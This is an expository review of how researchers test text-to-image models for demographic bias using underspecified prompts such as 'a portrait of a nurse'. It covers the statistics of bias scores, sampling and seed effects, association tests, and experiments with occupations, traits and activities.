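# Underspecified prompts as a test of bias in text-to-image models

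## What an underspecified prompt is, and what it is meant to reveal

Text-to-image models produce pictures from written descriptions. A common way to test them for bias is to describe a person only by their job and count who appears. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) did this with six models that anyone can download and run. They used the words "a portrait of a nurse" to ask each model for 100 realistic photographs, and sorted the results by eye. All 600 showed women. With "surgeon" in place of "nurse", HunyuanImage 2.1, at the time the highest-ranked of the downloadable models, produced 100 men. FLUX.1-dev produced 83 women and 17 men.

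A prompt is the text given to the model, and it is underspecified when it leaves out something that the picture has to show. For example, a prompt for a photograph of a nurse may not mention age, sex or skin colour, but the nurse in the picture has to look like someone of some age, sex and skin colour. Many papers call such prompts neutral. The group that a model mostly depicts in response is its demographic default. A generated nurse isn't a real person and has no true sex, so researchers count perceived gender, meaning how the figure would look to a viewer.

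These counts can differ widely between studies of the same model. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that 40% of 100 nurses generated by Stable Diffusion XL were men, but that model was one of six that produced no male nurses for Vandewiele and colleagues. Researchers choose the wording, settings and labelling, and any of these choices could explain a gap that wide.

### What the count estimates

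Developers train a text-to-image model on a very large collection of pictures with captions, much of it from the web. Many current models work by diffusion, which means that developers add random noise to the training pictures and the model learns to predict that noise, given the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in a few dozen steps, each guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the seed changes.

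So a model does not have one picture of a nurse. It defines a probability distribution over possible pictures given a text, and each generated image is a draw from that distribution. Write a for some attribute that the prompt leaves open, such as "looks like a man". The quantity that the method estimates is then

P(a | prompt) = the probability that a picture generated from the prompt shows a.

If k of n generated pictures show a, the estimated share is k/n. This estimate has ordinary sampling error. For example, finding no men in 100 pictures is compatible with a true share of men of up to about 3%.

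The distribution is conditioned on a whole prompt, but most conclusions are about something broader, such as nurses. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) defines one distribution for a single prompt and another that averages over several prompts about the same thing. For a cookie, the prompts included both likely settings and odd ones, such as a volcano crater, to test whether the cookie stayed round. In one case 98% of cookies did, a result the paper calls default behaviour. On its diversity score, which runs from 0 to 1, twelve models of that time averaged 0.44 within a single prompt and 0.57 across six. Pooling prompts can only raise such a score, so the informative part is the size of the increase. A count from one wording can make a default look more rigid than it is.

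A prompt can also specify one attribute and leave another open. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom at an ...", which specifies the sex of both people but not their race. All four image models they tested drew a white couple. Whether a prompt is open is a matter of judgement. When Dai and colleagues showed their neutral prompts one at a time to four language models, the models classed between 74% and 89% of them as neutral.

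### Why a picture has to fill things in

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) give the fullest account of the problem in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. They start from the premise that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture of the same scene contains. Nobody who writes "a man counting money in a car" mentions which side the steering wheel is on or what the banknotes look like, but a picture needs both. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting tool without naming one. People in pictures normally wear clothes, whether or not the caption mentions any.

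English grammar lets a writer describe someone without giving their gender, so prompts often leave it out. Hutchinson and colleagues expected that "a boss addressing workers" might produce a boss who looks male, because a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data when a prompt leaves a detail open. They made this prediction in a position paper that gave illustrations but no counts. Their reasoning applies to harmless details, such as a carpet's texture, as well as to stereotypes, such as a male boss, because the same mechanism fills in both.

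*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses a harsher term for this, "attribute hallucination", and applies it to any attribute in the image that the prompt does not imply. That definition seems too broad to be useful here. A realistic picture of a doctor has to look like some sort of person, so even a model that drew men and women equally often would count as hallucinating a gender in nearly every picture. The problem with a default is the pattern across many pictures, which cannot be seen in any single one.

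Hutchinson and colleagues set out two ideals for how a system should handle an open description. Under *Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out*, the picture should leave open whatever the text leaves open. The system could blur the background, draw a stick figure, or turn the person's back to the viewer. Under *Ambiguity In, Diversity Out*, the system should return a set of pictures that covers the range of meanings the text allows, so a request for "a boss" would produce pictures of many different people.

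Leaving the detail unclear is often impossible, because text and pictures are vague in different ways. "The man picked up the bat" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but an ordinary picture has to show one or the other. Even where it is possible, a user who wanted a portrait may not want a picture of someone facing away. Showing a varied set is more practical, as Hutchinson and colleagues also think, but it requires an application that returns several pictures. Somebody also has to decide which possibilities belong in the set and how to measure its variety in a socially appropriate way. The two approaches can be combined in a set where some pictures show varied faces and others obscure the face. Under either ideal, whatever the prompt does specify should appear, so a prompt for eight tall buildings should produce eight.

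Studies that count who appears in the pictures in effect test whether a model produces a varied set. They judge a whole batch, so a single picture of a female nurse is neither a pass nor a fail. They can't easily credit a model for being deliberately vague, because they treat a figure of unclear sex as a labelling problem. Vandewiele and colleagues replaced the 68 pictures, out of 15,000, in which they found no person or both a man and a woman.

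### From image search to image generators

Researchers were counting the people in pictures of jobs before models could generate them. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) took the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 job titles in July 2013 and had three paid online workers label every picture. They dropped jobs whose pictures were hard to label, such as "firefighter", where most of the pictures were dark silhouettes. For the remaining 45 jobs, they compared the share of women in the pictures with the share in US labour statistics. The search results slightly exaggerated the stereotype of each job and slightly under-represented women overall. For a job in which half the workers were women, about 45% of the pictures would show women.

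A search engine ranks existing pictures, so a skew in its results may come from the ranking or from the pictures available to it. Because a generator makes new pictures, any skew in its output comes from the model and the settings and software around it, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

*DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) applied the same kind of count to image generators. Its basic prompt was "a person who works as a/an", followed by one of 83 professions. Cho and colleagues generated nine images per prompt, labelled them mostly with software, and measured how far the results were from an even split. Kay and colleagues had used the real workforce as their baseline. Earlier work had added phrases about gender or skin colour to a prompt and observed what changed. Cho and colleagues presented their study as the first to measure these biases across many professions without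 adding such phrases. In the 2023 version of the paper, two of the three models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Karlo, generated only men as engineers and only women as library assistants.

Jobs have remained the standard case. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) covers 36 papers on bias in text-to-image models. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those 32 dealt with occupations.

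### Four claims from one count

Researchers use the same count to support four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a model has learned to associate a word with a group, that it makes an assumption when the prompt leaves a detail open, that a product treats groups unequally, and that the pictures harm viewers.

**A learned association.** To show that a model associates surgery with men, a researcher has to compare its images of surgeons with its images of something else, such as other jobs. FLUX.1-dev drew 83 women as surgeons, but it also drew 96 as paramedics and 80 as hospital directors. It leans towards women for most hospital jobs, so the unusual result is for cardiologists, 90 of whom were men. Cho and colleagues write that models learn these biases from web pictures and their captions, which is plausible, but their counts are of generated images, not training data. Testing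 the explanation also requires counting the training pictures and allowing for reporting bias, the tendency of caption writers to leave out what they take for granted.

A model can make a default assumption about a person's appearance without associating it with their job. In DALL-Eval, the three models drew mid-scale skin tones for almost every job, though perceived gender varied a lot by profession.

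Researchers also have to name the attribute in the prompt to tell whether a model is making an assumption or is generally unable to draw anything else. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each scene: one open, one asking for the stereotype and one asking for its opposite. Qwen-Image, a downloadable model, showed the stereotype in 52% of the pictures from open prompts and the opposite in 5%. The 52% is not a rate for prompts in general, because they kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes where the model leaned towards the stereotype. In scenes where every picture from the open prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every picture they sampled. So I think a strong default does more than fill gaps in a prompt, since it can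 also override what the prompt says.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that they use a separate process to fill in details the prompt leaves open. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with software, and trained simple classifiers to predict those labels from the model's internal activity during generation. The classifiers did better with activity from just after the layers where parts of the picture exchange information than with activity from after the layers where the text enters. Adjusting two to four of those picture layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, cut its distance from the target gender split from 0.56 to 0.09. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone because the adjustment changed who appeared in the pictures.

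Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about a picture while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was still generating it. The language model's accuracy on details in the prompt stayed about level from early steps to late ones, but its accuracy on details missing from the prompt tended to rise. Clothing and hair were among the clearest gains. This rise would be expected if Stable Diffusion determines the missing details during generation.

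**Unequal treatment by a product.** A commercial image generator combines a model with other software, which may automatically rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the model. Vandewiele and colleagues left out services such as DALL-E 3 for this reason, so their counts describe six models, not any company's service. Products can also fail to return a picture. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21% of the open requests from Dai and colleagues, mostly for scenes involving race, religion or profession. A count of finished pictures leaves out these requests.

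"Unequally" also needs a standard. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for a measured disparity and "fairness" for a target that somebody has to choose and defend. The target might be an even split, the real workforce, or equally good pictures for every group. Six hundred pictures of nurses that all show women are 50 percentage points away from an even split. They are closer to the real workforce, where men are a minority, and they don't show whether a request for a male nurse would work equally well.

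**Harm to viewers.** Wan and colleagues distinguish representational harms, which concern how pictures portray a group, from allocational harms, which concern who gets jobs, money or other opportunities. A skewed count may be grounds for concern about either, but it doesn't measure what viewers came to believe or do. Kay and colleagues tested viewers' beliefs in a separate experiment. They asked people what share of workers in a job were women, waited two weeks, showed them image search results with an altered mix of men and women, and asked again. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the second answer on average. People's original estimates, which were fairly accurate, mattered far more. The second question came immediately after the pictures, so the experiment could not show how long the shift lasted.

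## How a study is run: prompts, samples and scores

Claims about a model's defaults are based on counts, and researchers' choices about how to run a study can affect those counts. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure. They collected 100 words or phrases that describe a person without giving a gender, put each into the same template, and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of three downloadable models, 6,000 in all. Two people labelled the pictures as male, female or unclear. The team dropped the unclear ones and calculated a score for each prompt and each model.

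### Choosing categories and writing prompts

The choice of words can greatly change the result. Lyu and colleagues used 40 professions, 30 personality traits, and 10 each of activities, objects and places. On their scale from 0 (even) to 1 (one gender only), Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.75 overall but 0.91 for professions, so the other 60 words averaged about 0.65. A list of only professions would have given the same model a much worse score. Most researchers write their own lists, and Wan and colleagues found no common framework among the 36 papers they reviewed, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

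The attribute also has to be visible in the picture. Dai and colleagues checked this by naming each attribute in a prompt and testing whether software could recognise it in the result. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, the software recognised both the stereotype and its opposite in at most 12% of cases. A low count in those categories therefore doesn't show that a model avoids stereotypes.

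Most studies use a template such as "a photo of a nurse", which keeps everything but one word constant. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) objects that real prompts vary a lot in length and detail. Dai and colleagues compared templates with short scenes about the same subjects. A language model found no hint of the attribute being tested in 98% of the templates but in only 37% of the original scenes. However, a model could lean one way on a template and the other way on a scene. A template gives a cleaner test because it is less likely to hint at the attribute, but its result may not carry over to the prompts that people write.

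Using several wordings is a partial remedy. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic".

### Words added to get a visible face

Researchers need to see a face to label it, so they add words to the prompt to make that more likely. Lyu and colleagues asked for "one real person", using "one" to avoid groups and "real" to avoid cartoons and stick figures. Balestri added "photorealistic" for a similar reason.

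For *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tested DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in October 2022 with prompts such as "portrait of a friendly person". They included "portrait" to bring the face into view. DALL-E 2 mostly returned colour photographs, and they ran it again when it didn't. Midjourney tended to return artistic interpretations. A setting for photorealism produced mostly black-and-white pictures, and the words "color photograph" produced stylised colours that hid the skin tone. Adding "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film, worked, so they added it to the Stable Diffusion prompts too.

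These additions largely rule out an ambiguous picture, which is one of the two acceptable responses to an open prompt that Hutchinson and colleagues described. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge this. Even with the added words, at least one of their three labellers saw no cue to gender in 6% of the pictures from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and no cue to age in up to 11%. A study that adds such words also cannot show how often the models would have left gender or age open without them.

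The added words may also change who appears in the pictures. Captions that name a film stock probably come mostly from keen photographers, whose subjects may differ from the people in other pictures. Fraser and colleagues would have needed to run the same prompts without the phrase to measure this effect, but the pictures from those prompts were hard to label. Their comparisons between traits within one model are fairly reliable, because every prompt for that model had the same additions. Comparisons between DALL-E 2 and the other two models are weaker, because the prompts for DALL-E 2 did not include the film's name.

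### Generating and discarding pictures

The number of pictures per prompt varies widely. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* used 10, Fraser and colleagues used 12 for each trait word, and Balestri used 400. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 per profession in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. More pictures make the result for one wording more precise, but they don't show how much the result depends on that wording. For a claim about nurses in general, 40 pictures from each of ten wordings are usually better evidence than 400 from one.

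Some pictures will be unusable. Lyu and colleagues found that 12% showed several people, nobody, or no clear face. Researchers deal with such pictures in different ways:

- Lyu and colleagues dropped them.
- Vandewiele and colleagues replaced them.
- *BiasIG* (2026) describes software that tries again to read the picture and discards it after repeated failures.
- Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, refused to run any prompt twice, on grounds of research integrity.

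Dropping unclear pictures skews the results unless they would have shown the same mix of people as the clear ones. A simple check is to calculate the result for the two most extreme cases. In the data from Lyu and colleagues, 72% of the clear pictures showed men. The share of men would have been 64% if every unclear picture had shown a woman, and 76% if every one had shown a man. The discarded pictures can't change the conclusion here, but they could where the split is closer to even.

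Refusals can distort comparisons between models in the same way. Nano Banana 2 refused 245 of the open prompts from Dai and colleagues on all three attempts, so its average leaves them out, while the averages for other models include them.

### From labels to scores

People and software both make errors when labelling images, and researchers have to decide how to combine labels when people disagree. Fraser and colleagues gave darker skin a value of +1 and in-between skin a value of 0, then averaged their three labels, so two votes for "darker" and one for "in-between" made 0.67. A majority vote would have recorded 1 and hidden the disagreement. But averages can be ambiguous, since an average of zero for gender across a batch could mean equal numbers of men and women or that everyone looks androgynous.

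Lyu and colleagues used two scores from earlier work. The first applies to a single prompt:

prompt bias score = (men − women) / clear images

The score runs from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men). If 20 clear pictures show 8 men and 12 women, the score is (8 − 12)/20 = −0.2, a lean towards women in this sample. The 95% interval for the true share of men runs from about 22% to 61% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), or from −0.56 to +0.23 as a score. The model could therefore strongly favour women, draw both equally often, or modestly favour men.

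The second score summarises a whole model:

model bias score = mean over all prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

The vertical bars drop the sign. A model that drew only men as engineers and only women as nurses scores 1 with them, but would average zero across the two prompts without them. But the score no longer shows which gender the model draws more often, and it can't average zero even if the model is equally likely to draw men and women.

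### The floor that chance sets

Take a model that draws a man or a woman with equal probability for every prompt. In n pictures, the difference between the numbers of men and women has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √n. Dividing by n gives a standard deviation of 1/√n. For a roughly normal variable centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. So the expected score of this perfectly even model is

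chance floor ≈ 0.80 / √n.

That comes to 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.08 with 100.

| Clear pictures per prompt | 95% interval for the share of men when half the pictures show men | Average score of a perfectly even model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.08 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 49% to 51% | 0.01 |

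Adding more prompts doesn't lower the score an unbiased model would get by chance, because a chance surplus of men on one prompt and a chance surplus of women on another both raise the score. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed by proof and simulation that many common summaries of differences between groups have this problem. They studied gaps in classifier accuracy, but the mathematics is the same.

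The floor can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one team tests a perfectly even model with 20 pictures per prompt, and another tests a model that draws 55% men on every prompt, with 100 pictures per prompt. The even model will score about 0.18 and the uneven one about 0.12. This can also happen within a single study if one model produces more unclear pictures than another. Lyu and colleagues tested a software filter that threw away 81% of the clear pictures, leaving three or four per prompt. The score for one model, Dreamlike Photoreal, rose from 0.63 to 0.80, moving it from third place to second. Part of that rise was probably chance, since even a perfectly even model would average 0.375 with four pictures per prompt.

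Chance inflates the score much less when a model's skew is strong. If a model's true share of men is 60%, its true gap is 0.20 and its average score with 20 pictures is 0.24. If it draws only men, its score is not inflated. The three models that Lyu and colleagues tested scored between 0.63 and 0.75 by human labels. An unbiased model would average about 0.19 after some pictures are discarded, so chance explains little of the three models' skew.

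Chance matters more for some of their other figures. They report that only 6% of 300 combinations of prompt and model were unbiased. If "unbiased" means an exactly even split, a model equally likely to show a man or a woman would produce one in only 18% of sets of 20 pictures. They also report that nearly 90% of combinations scored beyond 0.2 in either direction. Such a model would do so 26% of the time. The most convincing of these results is that 32% of combinations produced only men, which such a model would do for about one prompt in a million.

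The easiest remedy is to print the floor next to the score. Another is to square the score and subtract the part that sampling noise is expected to add, which is the approach Lum and colleagues take with variances. For a prompt bias score s from n clear pictures, the corrected squared gap is

s² − (1 − s²)/(n − 1).

With 8 men and 12 women this gives 0.040 − 0.051, which is slightly below zero, so the sample is no evidence of a skew. When averaging over prompts, researchers should keep the negative values, because they offset positive errors on other prompts.

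A common way to put an interval around a score is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the data and recalculates the score each time. This resampling adds a second round of noise to data that already contain sampling noise. In simulations by Lum and colleagues where all groups were truly equal, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value in 1,000 runs. Intervals corrected for both rounds of noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

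### Reused seeds and repeated tests

Many researchers use the same list of seeds for every prompt so that others can reproduce the pictures. Picture 7 for "nurse" and picture 7 for "engineer" start from the same random noise, so they may have the same pose or layout, or even show similar-looking people. This makes no difference for a single prompt, because its pictures all start from different noise.

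Using the same seeds for every prompt can matter a lot for an average over many prompts, because seeds that happen to favour men may do so across the whole study. Suppose the sex of the person shown has a correlation of just 0.1 between pictures made from different prompts with the same seed. With 100 prompts and 20 seeds, the standard error of the overall share of men is then about 3.7 percentage points, instead of the 1.1 points that 2,000 independent pictures would give. Dai and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single pictures, which allows for similarity between pictures from the same prompt but not for seeds shared between prompts.

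Shared seeds help when comparing two prompts, because some of the noise cancels out. The researcher then needs a test for paired data, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the seeds where the two pictures get different scores. Ghosh and Caliskan left their seeds random because the public version of Stable Diffusion picked a new seed for each request, and they wanted to see what its users would see.

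Dai and colleagues also show that results from a few seeds can be misleading. Their measure of how far a scene leans towards a stereotype correlated at only 0.62 between seeds. They had selected scenes partly because the first three seeds leaned towards the stereotype. In a sample of the selected scenes, 87% leaned that way on the original seeds and 61% on three new ones. Researchers who select the most skewed prompts should measure them again with new images.

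With 20 pictures, a split of 15 to 5 is significant at the 5% level for one prompt chosen in advance. But if a researcher tests 100 prompts on a perfectly even model, about four will reach a split at least that uneven by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required split to 18 to 2. Researchers need a correction of this kind when they test a long list of professions and then name the ones that appear biased, but not for one planned test of a model's overall score.

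A significant result shows only that a gap probably isn't zero. Smith and colleagues found that most audits set a target, such as an even split, but no limit on how far a model may deviate from it and still pass. Small samples make such a limit hard to apply. Estimating a share near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 pictures per prompt.

### Naming the group and looking at the rest

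The studies described so far leave the group open and count who appears. Researchers can also name the group in the prompt and look at what else changes in the picture. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, call the usual design "context-to-gender" and the reverse "gender-to-context". The first might estimate how often pictures of a surgeon show a man, and the second how often pictures of a man show a tie. Neither estimate can replace the other, because a model could draw every nurse as a woman and still almost never show a hospital when prompted for "a woman".

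In *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), the same three researchers took the caption "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion" and wrote a masculine and a feminine version. They generated images for each version with Stable Diffusion 2.0, using the same 1,000 seeds. The objects in the images differed significantly between the versions, and images from the neutral caption were closer to the masculine ones. This suggests a male default, and the method doesn't require counting how many of the people shown are men.

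*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) applies the idea to eight objects and tests five models, including GPT Image-1 and Imagen 4. Each object had a basic prompt that named no group and nine prompts that named an age group, a gender or an ethnicity, with 20 pictures per prompt. The score measures how much the pictures differ from those for the basic prompt when a group is named. Two batches of 20 from the same prompt would also differ a little, so this score needs a chance baseline too. *BiasConnect* (2025) extends the design to links between attributes, such as whether specifying a worker's gender also changes their age or clothing, and uses 48 pictures per prompt.

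The reverse design avoids having to guess gender from a face, but it works only if the model follows the prompt. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for a woman mover, it drew men, and such images would be wrongly counted as pictures of women. Even a real difference between groups needs interpreting, since some differences in clothing are harmless and others are demeaning.

### The Text-to-Image Association Test

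Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, combined open prompts with prompts that name a group, and replaced the count with a measure of similarity between pictures. They modelled the test on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. To test whether a model links science with men and the arts with women, they did the following:

1. They wrote open prompts for both subjects, such as "a person studying science", using several words for each subject.
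2. They made male and female versions by replacing "person" with words such as "man", "boy", "woman" and "girl".
3. They generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1.
4. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. The cosine between two lists measures how similar the pictures are.
5. For each picture from an open prompt, they took its average similarity to the male pictures and subtracted its average similarity to the female pictures. This is its association score.
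6. They subtracted the average association score for the arts from the average for science.
7. They shuffled the two subjects' material together at random 1,000 times and recorded how often chance produced a larger difference. That share is the p-value.
8. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the association scores to get an effect size, d. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

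The same steps work with pleasant and unpleasant words in place of male and female ones, so the test can also cover subjects with no people in them. A positive d below means the first concept was closer to "pleasant" or "male".

| Concepts compared | Attributes | Effect size d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
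| European American and African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| Light and dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
| Straight and gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Judaism and Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| Science and arts | Male, female | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| Careers and family | Male, female | 0.64 | below 0.001 |

Four of the eight results have a p-value below 0.05, and three of them remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The exception is the surprising link between light skin and unpleasantness.

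Wang and colleagues also asked students to judge 20 pictures per concept from the open prompts. The students' answers mostly agreed with the test on the direction of bias but not on its strength. They judged 75% of the science pictures and 30% of the arts pictures to be closer to "male", a gap of 45 percentage points. The gap for careers and family was smaller, at 35 points, yet the test found a clear effect there and none for science and arts. The students' figures are rough because there were so few pictures, but a simple count might well have shown a skew that the test missed. Wang and colleagues warn that CLIP may add its own biases. Similarity can reflect lighting or background as well as the person.

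The general idea of measuring distance has better support. *SCALEX* (2025) compares an image model's internal representations of prompts that mention no gender with its representations of "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". Prompts whose representations were closer to that of the woman's portrait produced a larger share of pictures that CLIP labelled female.

The image test has the same layout as the human test, comparing two concepts against two attributes, and Wang and colleagues reused many of the psychologists' word lists. Both tests also give relative scores, so a model that drew only men for both science and the arts could score close to zero despite its strong male default.

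The analogy with the human test fails because the two tests measure different things. In the human test, people sort words and pictures with two keys as fast as they can. If someone is slower when "female" shares a key with "career" than with "family", psychologists take the delay as a sign of an association that the person may not be aware of. An image model does no timed sorting. Wang and colleagues take their mathematics from a later test for language models, which compares the numerical encodings of words. So when they call a model's biases "implicit", the word can mean only that the prompt didn't mention the attribute. They write that their near-zero result for Judaism and Christianity "overturns" the stereotype found in people, but pictures from one model can't show what people associate with either religion.

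## Experiments with occupations, traits and activities

Stable Diffusion became free to download in August 2022, and researchers soon tested it with ordinary prompts about people. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted it with "A photo of the face of", followed by one of ten descriptions, such as "an attractive person", or one of ten jobs. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt. Newer models have replaced the one they tested, but most later experiments follow the same plan.

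Bianchi and colleagues printed a random sample of ten pictures for each of the ten descriptions and gave no counts. The prompts "a thug" and "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, though some now had blue eyes.

The researchers also counted the pictures of people in different jobs by gender and race. They started with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, used CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and averaged the numbers for each group. They then assigned every generated picture to the group with the most similar average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real software developers in the United States, and all the housekeepers, nurses and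 flight attendants were women. The method had only three racial groups (white, Black and Asian), so a face that looked Latino or Middle Eastern had to be assigned to one of them. This makes the 99% figure uncertain, but probably not by enough to explain the gap of 43 percentage points.

The results for cooks and chefs don't fit the idea that a model exaggerates real differences. In the US workforce, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but Stable Diffusion depicted most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the model links whiteness with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. Their results for other well-paid jobs, such as pilot, fit this explanation, but they tested only ten jobs, which is too few to separate prestige from other differences between the jobs.

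Bianchi and colleagues chose their prompts to bring out striking cases, and they openly defend this choice as a way to make people aware of a risk. Their study is good evidence that ordinary words can produce stereotyped pictures, but it can't show how many ordinary words do.

### Predicting who will appear

Fraser and colleagues took their words from the ABC model, a social psychology theory of how people stereotype social groups. The model has three dimensions: agency (power and status), beliefs (progressive or conservative) and communion (warmth and honesty). They used 16 pairs of opposite traits from it, such as "powerless" and "powerful" or "threatening" and "benevolent", and predicted who would appear in the images from surveys of stereotypes in North America. For example, people in those surveys rate men as having more agency than women, so "powerful" should produce more men than "powerless".

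The study had 408 pictures from each of its three systems, 12 for each trait word and 24 for a plain "portrait of a person". The table shows how the predictions turned out. "No difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-agency words give more men | Correct | No difference | No difference |
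| High-agency words give lighter skin | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| High-agency words give older people | Correct | Opposite | No difference |
| Progressive words give lighter skin | Correct | No difference | Correct |
| Progressive words give younger people | No difference | Correct | Correct |
| Warm, honest words give more women | Correct | No difference | Correct |
| Warm, honest words give lighter skin | No difference | Opposite | Opposite |
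| Warm, honest words give older people | Opposite | Opposite | No difference |

Of the 24 tests, 13 showed a significant difference. Chance would produce one or two, so the trait words clearly affected who appeared. But only eight of the 13 differences went in the predicted direction, and if the directions were random, at least eight would match the predictions about 29% of the time. This calculation is rough because the same pictures contribute to several tests.

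The clearest result was for "poor", which produced mainly darker-skinned men in all three systems, more strongly than any other word. There were only 12 pictures per system, but the result held across systems from three separate companies, and Bianchi and colleagues also found dark skin in pictures generated for "a poor person".

The prediction failed most clearly for words about being untrustworthy or hostile. Surveys find that North Americans rate white people as warmer and more honest than Black people, so "threatening" should have produced darker skin than "benevolent". Instead, "threatening", "untrustworthy" and "unpleasant" produced lighter skin than their opposites in DALL-E 2, as did "threatening" and "dishonest" in Stable Diffusion.

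These failures suggest that a common explanation for biased pictures, that models copy people's stereotypes from the web, is incomplete. If it were complete, "threatening" should have produced darker skin, as "poor" did. If a researcher also counted lighter skin for "threatening" as a copied stereotype, no result could contradict the explanation.

One possible excuse for the theory is that the surveys and the prompts run in opposite directions. The surveys start from a group and ask about its traits, while the prompts start from a trait and produce a group. A model that draws mostly light-skinned people will do so for "threatening" too, whatever it has learned about the word. Comparing opposite traits removes this problem. For groups A and B and opposite traits t and u, Bayes' theorem gives

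[P(A | t) / P(B | t)] ÷ [P(A | u) / P(B | u)] = [P(t | A) / P(t | B)] ÷ [P(u | A) / P(u | B)].

The left side is how much the mix of people changes when the prompt changes from u to t. The right side is how strongly t is associated with group A, relative to u. The overall shares of A and B cancel out, so a general tendency to generate light-skinned people can't explain why "threatening" produced lighter skin than "benevolent".

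Fraser and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one reason for the failures. In one set of captioned photographs, for example, writers typically mentioned a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian. Some stereotypes may therefore never appear in captions. This could explain why an association is missing but not, by itself, why one is reversed. OpenAI had also changed DALL-E 2 to make the people in its pictures more varied, which might have affected its results. But Stable Diffusion's result was also reversed, even though its developer had taken a hands-off approach.

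The failures also limit what can be concluded from the pictures of thugs and terrorists. "Thug" and "terrorist" name particular kinds of people who often appear in news and films, while "threatening" could describe almost anyone. A model could therefore learn a strong racial association for the nouns but no association, or the opposite one, for the adjective. Both studies used models from 2022 and small sets of words, so they can't show how often this happens.

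### Everyday activities, places and objects

Later researchers could generate far more pictures. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 prompts that did not specify gender. The prompts covered 575 jobs, 500 objects, 737 places and 1,405 activities that US online workers said they had recently done. Each prompt had five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague".

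The researchers generated 40 pictures per prompt version with five downloadable models, for a total of 3.2 million. The models were two versions of FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the Medium and Large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Software labelled the perceived gender of the people in the pictures, and the researchers dropped pictures with no clear gender or with both men and women, which left 2.3 million. They sorted similar prompts into groups. The table gives the average share of women across the five models for some of the most uneven groups.

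| Type of prompt | Groups with the most women | Groups with the fewest women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, gaming 9% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Places for cars 7%, baseball 7% |
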